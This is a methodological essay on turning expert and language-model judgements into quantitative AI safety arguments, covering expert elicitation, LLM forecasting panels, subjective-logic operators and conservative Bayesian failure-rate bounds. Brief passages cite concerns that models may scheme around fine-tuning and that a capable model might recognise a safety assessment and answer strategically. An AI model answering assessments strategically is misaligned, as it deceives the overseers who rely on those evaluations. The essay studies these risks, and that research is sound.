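In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to turn AI test results into probabilities of harm. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating malware on its own. The experts then estimated the group's chance with help from a language model, given the hardest task the model could solve from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, working in two separate groups.

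The discussion clearly helped on the first task, where one expert's estimate dropped from 75% to 30%, close to everyone else's. The fourth task was much harder, and the published estimates from the five experts who answered it show a different pattern:

| | First estimates | Mean | Second estimates | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 52% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 58% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 34% | 33%, 33% | 33% |

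Within each group, the experts' answers moved closer together, while the gap between the groups grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B thought that isolated exercises reveal little about the messy work of real malware development. A company that had convened only one group would have seen close agreement and no sign that an equally qualified group would give a very different answer.

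The experts disagreed about what the test results meant, and a panel looking at heat maps would have the same problem. Its members could agree on which pixels are red and still disagree about how the network would behave at a site without cones. Murray and colleagues also excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question, although all the experts had received the same instructions.

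In a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) examined whether experts know how unsure to be. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and each had to give 50 estimates with ranges for a ransomware scenario. Experts whose best guesses are far from the group's average should presumably give wider ranges, since they have reason to doubt themselves. The correlation between this distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38, varying from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so the width of an expert's range was a poor guide to whether colleagues would agree. No one can observe the true values, so it is unknown whether the ranges contained them.

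### Weighting experts by known answers

Roger Cooke's "classical model" deals with this by testing the experts first. They answer calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't, and then the real ones. For every quantity, each expert gives a value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a value with a 95% chance of being high enough. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into the bins in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The method measures the mismatch between these proportions, p, and the observed ones, s:

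```
I = Σ sᵢ · ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

calibration = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees
              of freedom exceeds 2·N·I

weight      = calibration × information
```

N is the number of calibration questions. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as this expert by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't earn a large weight just by giving wide ones.

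Suppose two engineers answer 20 such questions (the results are invented). For the first, the four bins hold 2, 8, 9 and 1 of the true answers, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1, and her calibration score is 0.83. For the second, the bins hold 4, 6, 6 and 4, so his "90%" ranges contain only 12 of the 20 answers, and his score is 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, her opinion gets nearly 140 times the weight of his, regardless of seniority.

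Good calibration questions take expertise to write. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of the spread of an oyster parasite, describes preparing 15 with the help of two international specialists, who then couldn't join the panel because they had seen the answers.

Experts' judgements about model internals are hard to check because anyone knows the right answer for very few networks. The main exception is networks with planted flaws, but an engineer who is good at spotting planted flaws may be worse at spotting natural ones. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts struggle to give informed judgements at all when they have no earlier data to calibrate on.

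Yes-or-no claims also need more test cases than percentile ranges do. Suppose an engineer has called 20 claims 90% likely and 16 were true. If she were perfectly calibrated, 16 or fewer would be true about 13% of the time, so the record barely distinguishes her from somebody whose "90%" means 80%. If 80 of 100 claims were true, the difference would be clear.

Experiments on the network itself are an easier way to get known answers. After studying the heat maps, the engineer could predict how many of the 480 construction signs the network would misread if she blurred the background, covered the cones or removed the red border. Running the tests would then measure how well she can predict the network's behaviour from heat maps. That is most of what a safety argument needs from her, though it wouldn't show that she understands the mechanism.

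### What an explanation does to its reader

All these procedures assume that studying the evidence improves the experts' judgement. Some experiments suggest that studying explanations may mainly raise their confidence.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations didn't improve them further and made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people use a model to predict apartment prices. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs, but seeing how the model worked made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too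 much information to take in.

Even trained professionals can be unreliable judges of explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools and surveyed another 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

Most of these people were judging single outputs or using charts of tabular data, so the results don't provide an error rate for engineers who read heat maps of road signs. The closest evidence is the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in which people who had not been warned about spurious signals did not clearly reject a flawed classifier, whichever explanation they saw.

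The engineer's 91% therefore depends on both the heat-map method and her reading of the maps, so the company should test the two together. It could show her a mix of maps from sound and flawed networks, without saying which is which, and ask for a verdict on each. Suppose she says "very likely relies on the sign" for 18 of 20 sound networks, but also for 15 of 20 flawed ones. The likelihood ratio of her verdict is then 18/15, or 1.2, which raises a probability of 50% to only 55%. Without a test like this, her 91% shows only how convincing she finds the maps. She should also write down her probability before she opens the maps, so that a reviewer can see how much of her confidence came from them.

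### Language models as the experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, and their results are hard to reproduce. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the people with language models. They want a probability for each defeater in a safety case which argues that an AI system can't give serious help to cyberattackers.

Their panel consists of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers distribute 40 roles among the copies, such as "Economist" or "Policy Analyst", and use a high temperature setting, which makes the answers more varied. Each copy reads the question and returns a probability. If the standard deviation across the panel is below 10 percentage points, the process stops. Otherwise every copy receives a summary of the round and answers again, up to five times. The final figure is an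 average that gives more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions all appeared after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were known. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, but calibration is only part of accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen, even though the forecasts are useless. The panel avoided extreme probabilities more than the humans did, so its better calibration may partly reflect caution.

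The panel then assessed eight defeaters. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the defeater that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Ten repetitions of the whole procedure produced standard deviations of only 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage, and it does help an auditor who wants to reproduce a figure. It doesn't show that the figure is accurate, because a panel with a constant bias would be just as consistent.

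For the Metaculus questions, they also put 95% intervals around the panel's own forecasts by giving each forecast the weight of ten observations. These observations are imaginary, like the 24.7 trials behind the engineer's sentence.

Lorenz and Fritz tested a similar procedure more thoroughly, with newer models and panels of five. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. But the panellists' ranges contained the true value in only 39–80% of cases. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates was negative on two of the three benchmarks. The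 panel's skill evidently came largely from what the models already knew about well-known AI systems, and they would have no such knowledge of a company's own sign classifier.

### Fifty experts who make the same mistake

Averaging works because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If every pair of experts has errors with correlation ρ, a panel of n is only as good as a smaller number of independent experts:

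```
effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)
```

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions, and cited 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Fifty experts whose errors correlate at 0.77 are equivalent to 1.3 independent experts, compared with 4.6 at a correlation of 0.2. Errors from copies of a single model would probably be even more correlated than errors from models built by three companies.

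The figure of 0.77 probably overstates the problem. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who both say 50% for every coin toss have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has misjudged anything. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this weakness by looking only at questions that two models both got wrong. It found that the models often chose the same wrong answer, especially if both were accurate, so using better models may make a panel less diverse.

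Lorenz and Fritz found a clear example of a shared mistake. A briefing on ransomware listed the share of victims who pay, 30%, and the average payment among those who do, $550,000. The question was about the average payment, but in both the GPT-5.1 panel and the Claude panel, four of the five "experts" multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. They agreed because they had read an ambiguous question the same way, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right. The estimates recovered once the researchers reworded the question.

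Assigning roles does little to prevent this. In the same study, first-round answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points when one model played different roles, and by 4.8 points when different models played the same role. After the panel had seen its own summary, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points and the second only to 4.4. A small spread after such a process is therefore weak evidence of certainty. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) similarly reports that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one model.

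A panel should draw on models from several developers, and including a less accurate one may help. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace in the best group. It ranked third in accuracy, but its forecasts differed most from the rest. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) combined 15 models using weights learned from earlier questions. The combination beat every individual model, but the models remained substantially less accurate than a prediction market.

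Simulated experts' estimates of AI risk can usually be compared only with human opinion, because there is no outcome to check them against. In the ransomware study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's, and nobody can say which was closer to the truth.

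Jackson and colleagues are also concerned that using language models to assess the risks of language models is circular. A model with a systematic bias about AI systems might apply it to its own successors, and a more capable one might recognise that it is taking part in a safety assessment and answer strategically. This matters less for a sign classifier, because the company could give a language-model panel the same blind test as its engineers. In a day, the panel could judge maps from hundreds of networks known to be sound or flawed, which would be enough to measure its hit and false-alarm rates much more precisely than a human reader's.

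## How are converted judgements combined with test results in one argument?

The engineer now has two opinions about her sign classifier. The test result, 470 hits and 10 misses, gives (0.975, 0.021, 0.004), and her sentence about the heat maps gives (0.874, 0.051, 0.075). Subjective logic has several operators for combining two opinions into one. They give very different answers, and she can't tell from the numbers alone which one to use.

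### Weakening a test result

Trust discounting weakens an opinion according to how far we trust its source. If A is our opinion of the source and X is what the source reports, the result is:

```
belief        b = b_A · b_X
disbelief     d = b_A · d_X
uncertainty   u = d_A + u_A + b_A · u_X
```

When we distrust a source, we treat its claim as uncertain rather than false. For example, an unreliable witness who says a traffic light was green gives us no reason to think it was red.

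Herd and Burton use this operator to discount their recall (the share of signs found) by the network's calibration, since a badly calibrated network may produce misleading counts of hits and misses. With the misprinted uncertainty of 0.0002 corrected to 0.004, the calibration opinion is (0.991, 0.004, 0.004), and the calculation becomes:

```
b = 0.9914 × 0.9751                     = 0.967
d = 0.9914 × 0.0207                     = 0.021
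u = 0.0045 + 0.0041 + 0.9914 × 0.0041   = 0.013
```

The published opinion is (0.971, 0.021, 0.01). The corrected opinion has a 95% interval from about 0.94 to 0.99, so the advice to assume a recall of no more than 94% still holds.

The discount is harsher than it looks. A calibration opinion that is 99% favourable removes two-thirds of the weight of the 480 test images, because the resulting uncertainty of 0.013 corresponds to only about 155 trials. However many images a team tests, the discounted result never counts for more than 2·b_A/(1 − b_A) trials, where b_A is the belief in the source. If b_A is 0.9, the limit is 18 trials. When Herd and Burton also discount by dataset coverage, the lower end of their interval is 0.91 at 99% coverage and 0.70 at 90%. The formula therefore cancels more than 460 test images when a tenth of the listed road conditions are missing, although nobody decided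 that it should.

### Adding evidence and requiring two claims

Cumulative fusion is for independent evidence about the same claim. Jøsang (2018), in *Categories of Belief Fusion*, derives it by converting each opinion back into successes and failures, adding them up, and converting the totals into a new opinion:

```
b = (b_A·u_B + b_B·u_A) / (u_A + u_B − u_A·u_B)
u =       u_A·u_B       / (u_A + u_B − u_A·u_B)
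```

If the engineer tested another 480 signs and again missed 10, fusion would leave the proportions almost unchanged and halve the uncertainty.

Multiplication is for two different claims that must both hold. *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables* (2018) gives the general formula, which simplifies when both base rates are 0.5:

```
b = b_X·b_Y + (b_X·u_Y + u_X·b_Y) / 3
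d = d_X + d_Y − d_X·d_Y
u = u_X·u_Y + 2·(b_X·u_Y + u_X·b_Y) / 3
```

The new base rate is 0.25, and the new expected probability is the product of the two original expected probabilities. Co-multiplication is the matching operator for arguments in which either of two claims is enough.

### One finding in three roles

The engineer could treat her heat maps as a reason to trust the test result, and discount the result by them. She could instead treat them as more evidence that the network finds signs, and fuse them with the result. Or her argument could require both that the network finds signs and that it relies on the sign itself, in which case she would multiply the two.

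The table shows the results for her original opinion and for two others with the same uncertainty. In one, the expected probability that the network relies on the sign is 0.84 instead of 0.91. The other swaps belief and disbelief, so the maps suggest that the network relies on the background.

| Role of the heat maps | Expected probability | Lower end of 95% interval | Expected, if maps score 0.84 | Expected, if maps point to the background |
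|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount the test result | 0.917 | 0.74 | 0.883 | 0.52 |
| Add to the test result | 0.976 | 0.96 | 0.972 | 0.93 |
| Second required claim | 0.891 | 0.78 | 0.821 | 0.09 |

Lowering the score from 0.91 to 0.84 changes the result by 0.004 to 0.07, depending on the role. Changing the role alone changes the result by up to 0.085. The role can therefore matter more than the score, although teams will probably spend much more time arguing about the score.

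The last column is a good check on whether a role makes sense. Under fusion, the engineer would remain 93% confident after finding strong signs that her network relies on the background. Fusion is the wrong operator here because the heat maps and the test result are about different claims, and imaginary trials about one can't be added to real trials about the other. Discounting gives 0.52, close to the base rate, because the finding removes nearly all the value of the test. Multiplication gives 0.09 because the argument requires the network to rely on the sign. Either discounting or multiplication could be right, depending on what the argument claims.

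### Zadeh's two doctors

The choice of operator has been a problem for decades. Dempster's rule, the original way to combine belief functions, multiplies the masses on which two sources agree, discards those on which they conflict, and scales up what is left so that it sums to 1. In 1984, Lotfi Zadeh published an example in which the rule gives an unreasonable result. One doctor gives diagnosis X a belief of 0.99 and diagnosis Y 0.01. Another gives diagnosis Z 0.99 and Y 0.01. They overlap only on Y, with a mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and scaling this up to 1 makes Y certain, even though both doctors had almost ruled it out.

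Jøsang replies that Dempster's rule is sound but is misapplied here. He applies the same numbers to two friends choosing a film. One strongly prefers *Black Dust*, the other strongly prefers *White Powder*, and both would accept *Grey Matter*, so that is the only film they can see together. For doctors, who might be wrong, he recommends averaging their opinions, weighted by confidence.

I think this answers Zadeh's objection, but it leaves the analyst with more responsibility, because Jøsang's selection procedure starts with understanding the situation, and no formula can do that. His film example also shows how fragile the rule is. If each friend moves 0.01 of belief from their favourite film to uncertainty, the support for *Grey Matter* falls from 1 to 0.015.

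### What happens if the assumption is false?

Conditional deduction derives an opinion on a conclusion from an opinion on a premise and two conditional opinions, one for the case where the premise is true and one for the case where it is false. It extends a standard rule of probability:

```
P(conclusion) = P(premise)     · P(conclusion | premise)
              + P(not premise) · P(conclusion | not premise)
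```

Herd and colleagues built their 2024 safety argument for a sign classifier around this operator. They gave the premise, that the camera was working within its limits, an expected probability of 0.911. For the case where the premise was true, they used a test with 500 hits and 10 misses, which gave an expected probability of 0.979. If the premise was false, the system was supposed to detect this and switch itself off. They assumed they knew nothing about whether it would, so they entered complete uncertainty, (0, 0, 1).

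The result was (0.89, 0.018, 0.092), with an expected probability of 98%. This is surprisingly high. Their own table gives the unknown case an expected probability of 0.5, and with that value the rule above gives:

```
0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5 = 0.936
```

The difference comes from the base rate. The expected probability is b + a·u, so the printed figures imply a base rate a of (0.98 − 0.89)/0.092, or about 0.98. Jøsang's operator doesn't let the user choose this number. It requires the base rate of the conclusion to agree with the base rate of the premise (here 0.5) and with both conditional opinions:

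```
a = 0.5 · (0.977 + 0.004·a) + 0.5 · (0 + 1·a)
a = 0.977 / 0.996 = 0.98
```

The second bracket, the unknown case, contains no evidence, so it takes the value a, which the known case determines. This amounts to assuming that the system works as well with a faulty camera as with a good one. The opinion about the camera therefore doesn't affect the expected probability. Even if the engineers knew that the camera was broken, the expected probability would still be 98%, although with an uncertainty of 1.

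The 98% is arithmetically correct, but it would mislead anyone who read it without the uncertainty. The base rate also affects the lower end of the interval, which Herd and colleagues report as 0.896 in their table. With a base rate of 0.5, it would be about 0.80.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, state the rule that gives 94%, in which 0.5 represents full ignorance. They advise against using it because probabilities may suggest more precision than the underlying knowledge can support. A more cautious option is to assume that the system always fails when the assumption is false, which gives 89%. The same evidence can therefore support 98%, 94% or 89%, depending on how the argument treats the system's unknown performance when the assumption is false.

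Deduction is still the best fit for the engineer's heat maps, because it forces her to ask the question that discounting hides. Her premise is that the network relies on the sign. If it does, she can use the test result. If it relies on the background, she needs to know how often it would find signs on the road:

| Share of signs found if the network relies on the background | Expected probability overall |
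|---|---|
| None | 0.891 |
| Half | 0.935 |
| As many as in the test | 0.977 |

The top row matches the result for a second required claim. Discounting gives a lower figure than the middle row, 0.917, because it applies the value of one half to her uncertainty as well as her disbelief. She can't tell from the heat maps which row is right, so she would need to test the network at sites where the background is misleading.

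### Doubts as operators

Herd and Burton's discounting can express a general lack of trust, but reviewers usually have more specific objections. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A reviewer could rebut the engineer's claim by showing that the network changed its answer when the background was replaced, or undercut it by showing that the heat-map method gives the same maps for a random network.

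*Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) turns defeaters into operators. A later paper by Herd and Heinemann names two of them, the "skeptical challenger" and the "refuting challenger". The refuting challenger moves belief to disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged, while the skeptical challenger presumably moves belief to uncertainty.

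Suppose a reviewer holds a doubt about the heat maps with a belief of 0.3, and each operator moves 30% of the engineer's belief. The skeptical challenger moves it to uncertainty, which gives (0.612, 0.051, 0.337) and an expected probability of 0.78. The refuting challenger moves it to disbelief, which gives (0.612, 0.313, 0.075) and an expected probability of 0.65. If the doubt is that the maps are unfaithful, only the skeptical challenger's result is reasonable, because an unfaithful map is no evidence that the network relies on the background.

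Diemert lists among the main limitations of quantitative methods that they neglect defeaters. His language, Certus, represents a defeater as a fuzzy set, like any other belief. According to *Certus* (2025), users can write their own formulas for passing belief up the argument, so nobody can prove in advance that every formula handles defeaters properly. The software therefore checks each formula against 12 rules before calculating anything.

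Under Assurance 2.0, a framework that Barrett and colleagues follow, a safety case is incomplete and doesn't support its top claim until the team has refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. This is stricter than using the operators, which still produce a number for an argument with an open doubt, and that number may be high enough to pass.

### Operators for a whole argument

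In 2026, Herd and colleagues proposed a single scheme that assigns an operator to every link in an argument. They multiply opinions when a strategy splits a claim into parts that must all hold, use co-multiplication when it offers alternatives, and use fusion when it gathers several pieces of evidence for one claim. They then use conditional deduction to pass each combined result to the claim above, so someone has to give two opinions for every link, one on how likely the upper claim is if the support holds and one on how likely it is if the support doesn't hold.

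They also fix the weakness in the 2024 example. Where data about the second case are sparse, they recommend assuming high disbelief and documenting that assumption. After an assumption has weakened one claim, the team marks it as used so that nobody applies it again higher up in the argument.

In their worked example, every link has an opinion of (0.95, 0, 0.05) if the support holds and complete disbelief if it doesn't. Even when they enter total belief in all the evidence, belief falls to 0.95, 0.91 and finally 0.86 on the longest path to the top claim. With more realistic evidence it ends at 0.74. This drop is a useful warning about long arguments, but it also means that the result depends on how many steps the argument is divided into, so a team could raise its confidence by merging two steps into one. The 0.95 is also an illustrative figure, and experts have to supply more such figures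 as the argument grows.

### Updating the argument on the road

A safety argument can also change after the car is in use. Herd and Heinemann attach a "safety performance indicator" to a claim, which is a measurement with a threshold that the system should meet if the claim is true. For their cone detector, they look at ten video frames at a time and count the frames in which it misses too many cones. They fuse the evidence from each set of ten with the existing opinion, then apply the refuting challenger in proportion to the violations.

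The second step makes a big difference. Suppose the detector starts with a belief of 0.956 from its original test, then violates the threshold in two of the next ten frames. Adding the counts would lower the belief by less than 0.001, but if the challenger moves belief in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator, which is 2/12, the belief drops to about 0.80. Recovery through clean frames alone would then take nearly 900 sets of ten. Herd and Heinemann start from a less certain opinion to allow for unknown data quality, which also makes recovery faster.

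They say that the method isn't Bayesian and that they chose it because a violation should trigger a prompt response. It may work well as an alarm, but an engineer can no longer read 0.80 as an estimate of how often the detector succeeds, so she shouldn't use it as one in another calculation.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep the ordinary counts but separate them by driving situation. They tested an object detector on a public collection of driving images, where it found 16,101 people and missed 8,549. It found 65% of people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. When they combine the situations by deduction, the expected probability is the same as for the pooled data but the uncertainty is 21 times as large, so the 24,650 observations are equivalent to about 1,150.

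They present the pooled result as overconfident. That criticism is fair for a car that will meet a different mix of conditions, but much of the increase in uncertainty may come from the method. It applies the prior weight of 2 to each situation separately, so averaging k situations in proportion to their data gives an uncertainty of about 2k/n instead of 2/n, even if the detector performs identically in all of them. The separate figures are more informative than the combined one, and explanations could help choose the categories. If the engineer's heat maps suggest that orange cones affect the detector, she can count sites with and without cones separately.

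### Evidence that shares a source

Cumulative fusion, multiplication and co-multiplication all assume that the opinions are independent, which Herd and colleagues define as resting on separate bodies of information. They concede that this assumption often fails in real arguments, and they leave a systematic treatment to future work.

Suppose ten engineers study the same twenty heat maps and all reach the opinion (0.874, 0.051, 0.075). Fusing their opinions gives an uncertainty of 0.008, equivalent to 247 trials, or about half the weight of the 480-image test. Jøsang has an averaging operator for this situation. He illustrates it with a jury, where adding jurors doesn't add evidence because they all heard the same case. Averaging the ten identical opinions returns the original one, worth 24.7 trials.

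Most evidence falls between these extremes. If the engineers' errors had a correlation of 0.77, like those of the three language models in Spiro's study, ten engineers would count as 1.3 independent experts, or 31 trials. But somebody would have to measure that correlation. Defining a correlation between a heat map and a test result from the same network is even harder.

Herd and Burton's calibration example has the same problem. The ten missed signs count as failures in the recall opinion, and again in the sum of squared errors used to discount that opinion. They should add at least 2.5 to the sum, because the network can't have given any missed sign a probability above 50%. The published total for all 480 signs is only 2.148, so it can't come from the formula as printed. Using 2.5 instead barely changes the result.

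The risk of assuming that claims are independent depends on whether the argument needs all of them or only one. If it needs ten claims, each with a probability of 0.95, multiplying the probabilities gives 0.60. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, so the error is more likely to be on the cautious side. Assuming independence is riskier when any one of the claims would be enough. Two monitors that each catch 90% of failures catch 99% between them if they are independent, but only 90% if they miss the same ones. A heat map and a concept score that use the same gradients could fail together in this way.

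### A failure rate and a one-off fact

The test result is about a rate, whereas the engineer's 0.91 is her degree of belief in one fact about the network. Multiplying the two gives 0.891, the probability that the network relies on the sign and will find the next sign in its input. It doesn't mean that the network finds 89% of signs.

The difference matters in a fleet of cars, because a 2% miss rate produces scattered misses in every car, whereas a 9% chance that the network relies on the background means that either every car has the flaw or none does. If they all have it, driving more carefully in the average case won't help.

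A Beta distribution can't represent this situation well. The share of signs found is probably close to 0.977 if the engineer is right about the sign, but it could be far lower if she is wrong. An accurate curve would have a tall peak near 0.977 and a low, wide spread elsewhere. Discounting blends the two cases into one curve, which gives the network only about a 40% chance of meeting the invented target of 95%. Keeping the cases separate gives a chance of at least 91%, assuming that the test result holds on the road if the network relies on the sign. Herd and Burton say that further empirical work is needed to show how well their discounted distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

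Jøsang has a partial remedy for one-off facts, such as whether Oswald shot Kennedy. After fusing the evidence, he converts as much belief and disbelief as possible into uncertainty without changing the expected probability. The engineer's opinion would become (0.823, 0, 0.177), equivalent to about 9 imaginary trials instead of 25. Discounting the test result by this opinion gives 0.893 instead of 0.917, although she is as sure as before that the network relies on the sign.

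A simpler remedy is to put the rate inside the claim. Hafver and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, recommend claims such as "the failure probability is less than 10⁻³ per year", with the statistical analysis as evidence. The engineer would claim that the network misses at most 5% of construction signs. Based on the test data, this claim has a probability of 99.9%, which falls to 91% if the claim also requires that the network relies on the sign. Nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the heat maps, and testing more images like those in the test set would not reduce that part.

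## Can knowledge of how a model works support a claim about its failure rate?

A few hundred photographs are enough to test the claim that a network misses at most 5% of construction signs. Other safety claims involve failures so rare that no feasible test would produce one. For these claims, knowledge of how the system works could justify a prior belief about the failure rate, which test results then update, or it could be used directly in a calculation of the rate.

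### Why testing is not enough for an airliner

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain the problem with an example from aviation. Catastrophic failures of a commercial aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of that type. Those aircraft make about 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of 90 minutes each, so the catastrophic failure rate has to be around 10⁻⁹ per hour or lower.

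Suppose a system has run for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it. The chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is then only about 50%. We can derive this by treating each hour as a trial and all failure rates q as equally plausible at the start. After n passes, the density of q is (n+1)(1−q)ⁿ, so:

```
P(next n hours pass) = ∫ (n+1)(1−q)ⁿ · (1−q)ⁿ dq
                     = (n+1) / (2n+1)
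                     ≈ 1/2
```

Showing even a 50% chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours would therefore take 10⁹ hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

Regulators certify aircraft anyway, and the safety record suggests they are right to. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this works because engineers have good reason to expect few or no critical faults before statistical testing starts, for example because they have verified the software against its specification. If they are 95% sure there are none, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. They also don't need assurance for the whole fleet's lifetime on the first day, because they can start with a few aircraft and a few months, then count the hours flown as further evidence. With this approach, 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

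### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers can be 95% confident that a system has no critical faults without knowing how often it would fail if it had some. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which engineers can rarely justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only θ, the probability that the failure rate is zero, and assumes the worst case for how the remaining probability is spread across other rates.

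Suppose for now that the rate is either zero or one other value, q. A system with a rate of zero always passes n trials, and one with a rate of q passes them all with probability (1−q)ⁿ. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of q after n passes, and multiplying by q gives the expected failure rate:

```
P(rate is q | n passes) = (1−θ)(1−q)ⁿ / (θ + (1−θ)(1−q)ⁿ)

expected rate           = (1−θ)·q·(1−q)ⁿ / (θ + (1−θ)(1−q)ⁿ)
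```

The worst case is the value of q that maximizes the expected rate. A very small q adds little to that rate, and a large q makes n passes unlikely, so the maximum lies in between, close to 1/n. Spreading the remaining probability over several rates can't raise this maximum, because the expected rate then becomes a ratio of two averages, which can't exceed the highest of the separate ratios.

For θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the worst q is about 0.00104:

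```
(1 − 0.00104)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.353

expected rate ≈ (0.1 × 0.00104 × 0.353) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.353)
              ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁵
```

If we instead treat all rates as equally plausible at the start, the expected rate after 1,000 passes is 1/1,002, or about 10⁻³, which is 25 times as high. Reaching 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ from that starting point would take about 25,400 failure-free trials. The 90% belief therefore lowers the expected rate as much as more than 24,000 additional failure-free trials would. By comparison, the opinion that the grid produced from the engineer's sentence about her heat maps was equivalent to only 25 trials.

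| Belief that the rate is zero (θ) | Worst-case expected rate after 1,000 passes | Passes needed for the same rate if all rates start equally plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,600 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 25,400 |
| 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 270,000 |

Raising θ from 0.9 to 0.99 improves the result about as much as running ten times as many tests, and it takes much less work. But hardly anyone has a track record long enough to show that the claims they are 99% sure of turn out true more often than the claims they are 90% sure of.

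The same method shows how much of the aviation result comes from the prior. If engineers are 95% sure that a system can't fail, its chance of surviving any number of hours is at least 95% even before they test it. After n failure-free hours, the worst-case chance of surviving another 10n hours rises only to about 96%, while the worst-case chance of surviving another n hours rises to nearly 99%.

### A learned model is unlikely to have a failure rate of zero

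A failure rate of zero is a reasonable hypothesis for a small conventional program, because the program may contain no critical fault. A proof that it meets its specification is strong evidence that it contains none. A sign classifier, however, has no complete specification of what a construction sign looks like in every kind of light and weather. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, note that a model is perfectly robust only if it withstands every possible disturbance of every input, which is very rarely achievable.

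The engineer's network missed 10 of 480 signs, so she already knows its failure rate isn't zero. Even one miss would have reduced the probability of a zero rate from θ to 0. The remaining probability could then lie at any rate up to 1, so the method would give no useful bound.

A more plausible prior for a learned model is that its failure rate is at most some small value ε, with probability θ. The worst case after n passes puts all of θ exactly at ε, and the algebra then reduces to:

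```
worst-case rate = ε + (1−ε) × (worst-case rate for a prior on zero)
```

With ε = 10⁻⁴, θ = 0.9 and 1,000 passes, the result is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. With ε = 10⁻³, it is slightly over 10⁻³, no better than if all rates had been equally plausible before testing. More testing shrinks only the second term, so the result can never fall below ε. Claiming a rate of 10⁻⁶ this way requires a reason, independent of the tests, to believe the rate is 10⁻⁶ or lower.

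This prior has the same weakness when a failure occurs, because the worst case can still put θ at zero, which is below ε. The engineer could prevent this by adding a lower limit. Suppose she is 90% sure that the miss rate is between 1% and 5%. After 10 misses in 480 signs, her worst-case expected rate is about 5%, more than twice the 2.1% she observed. Conservative inference is useful for systems that pass all their tests but adds little for a classifier with an ordinary error rate.

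### Where could the prior come from?

Dong and colleagues try to supply this kind of prior knowledge for neural networks. Their method estimates the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong within small regions of the input space, and weights each region by how often the system will meet such inputs in use:

```
misclassification rate = Σ (probability of region) × (error rate in region)
```

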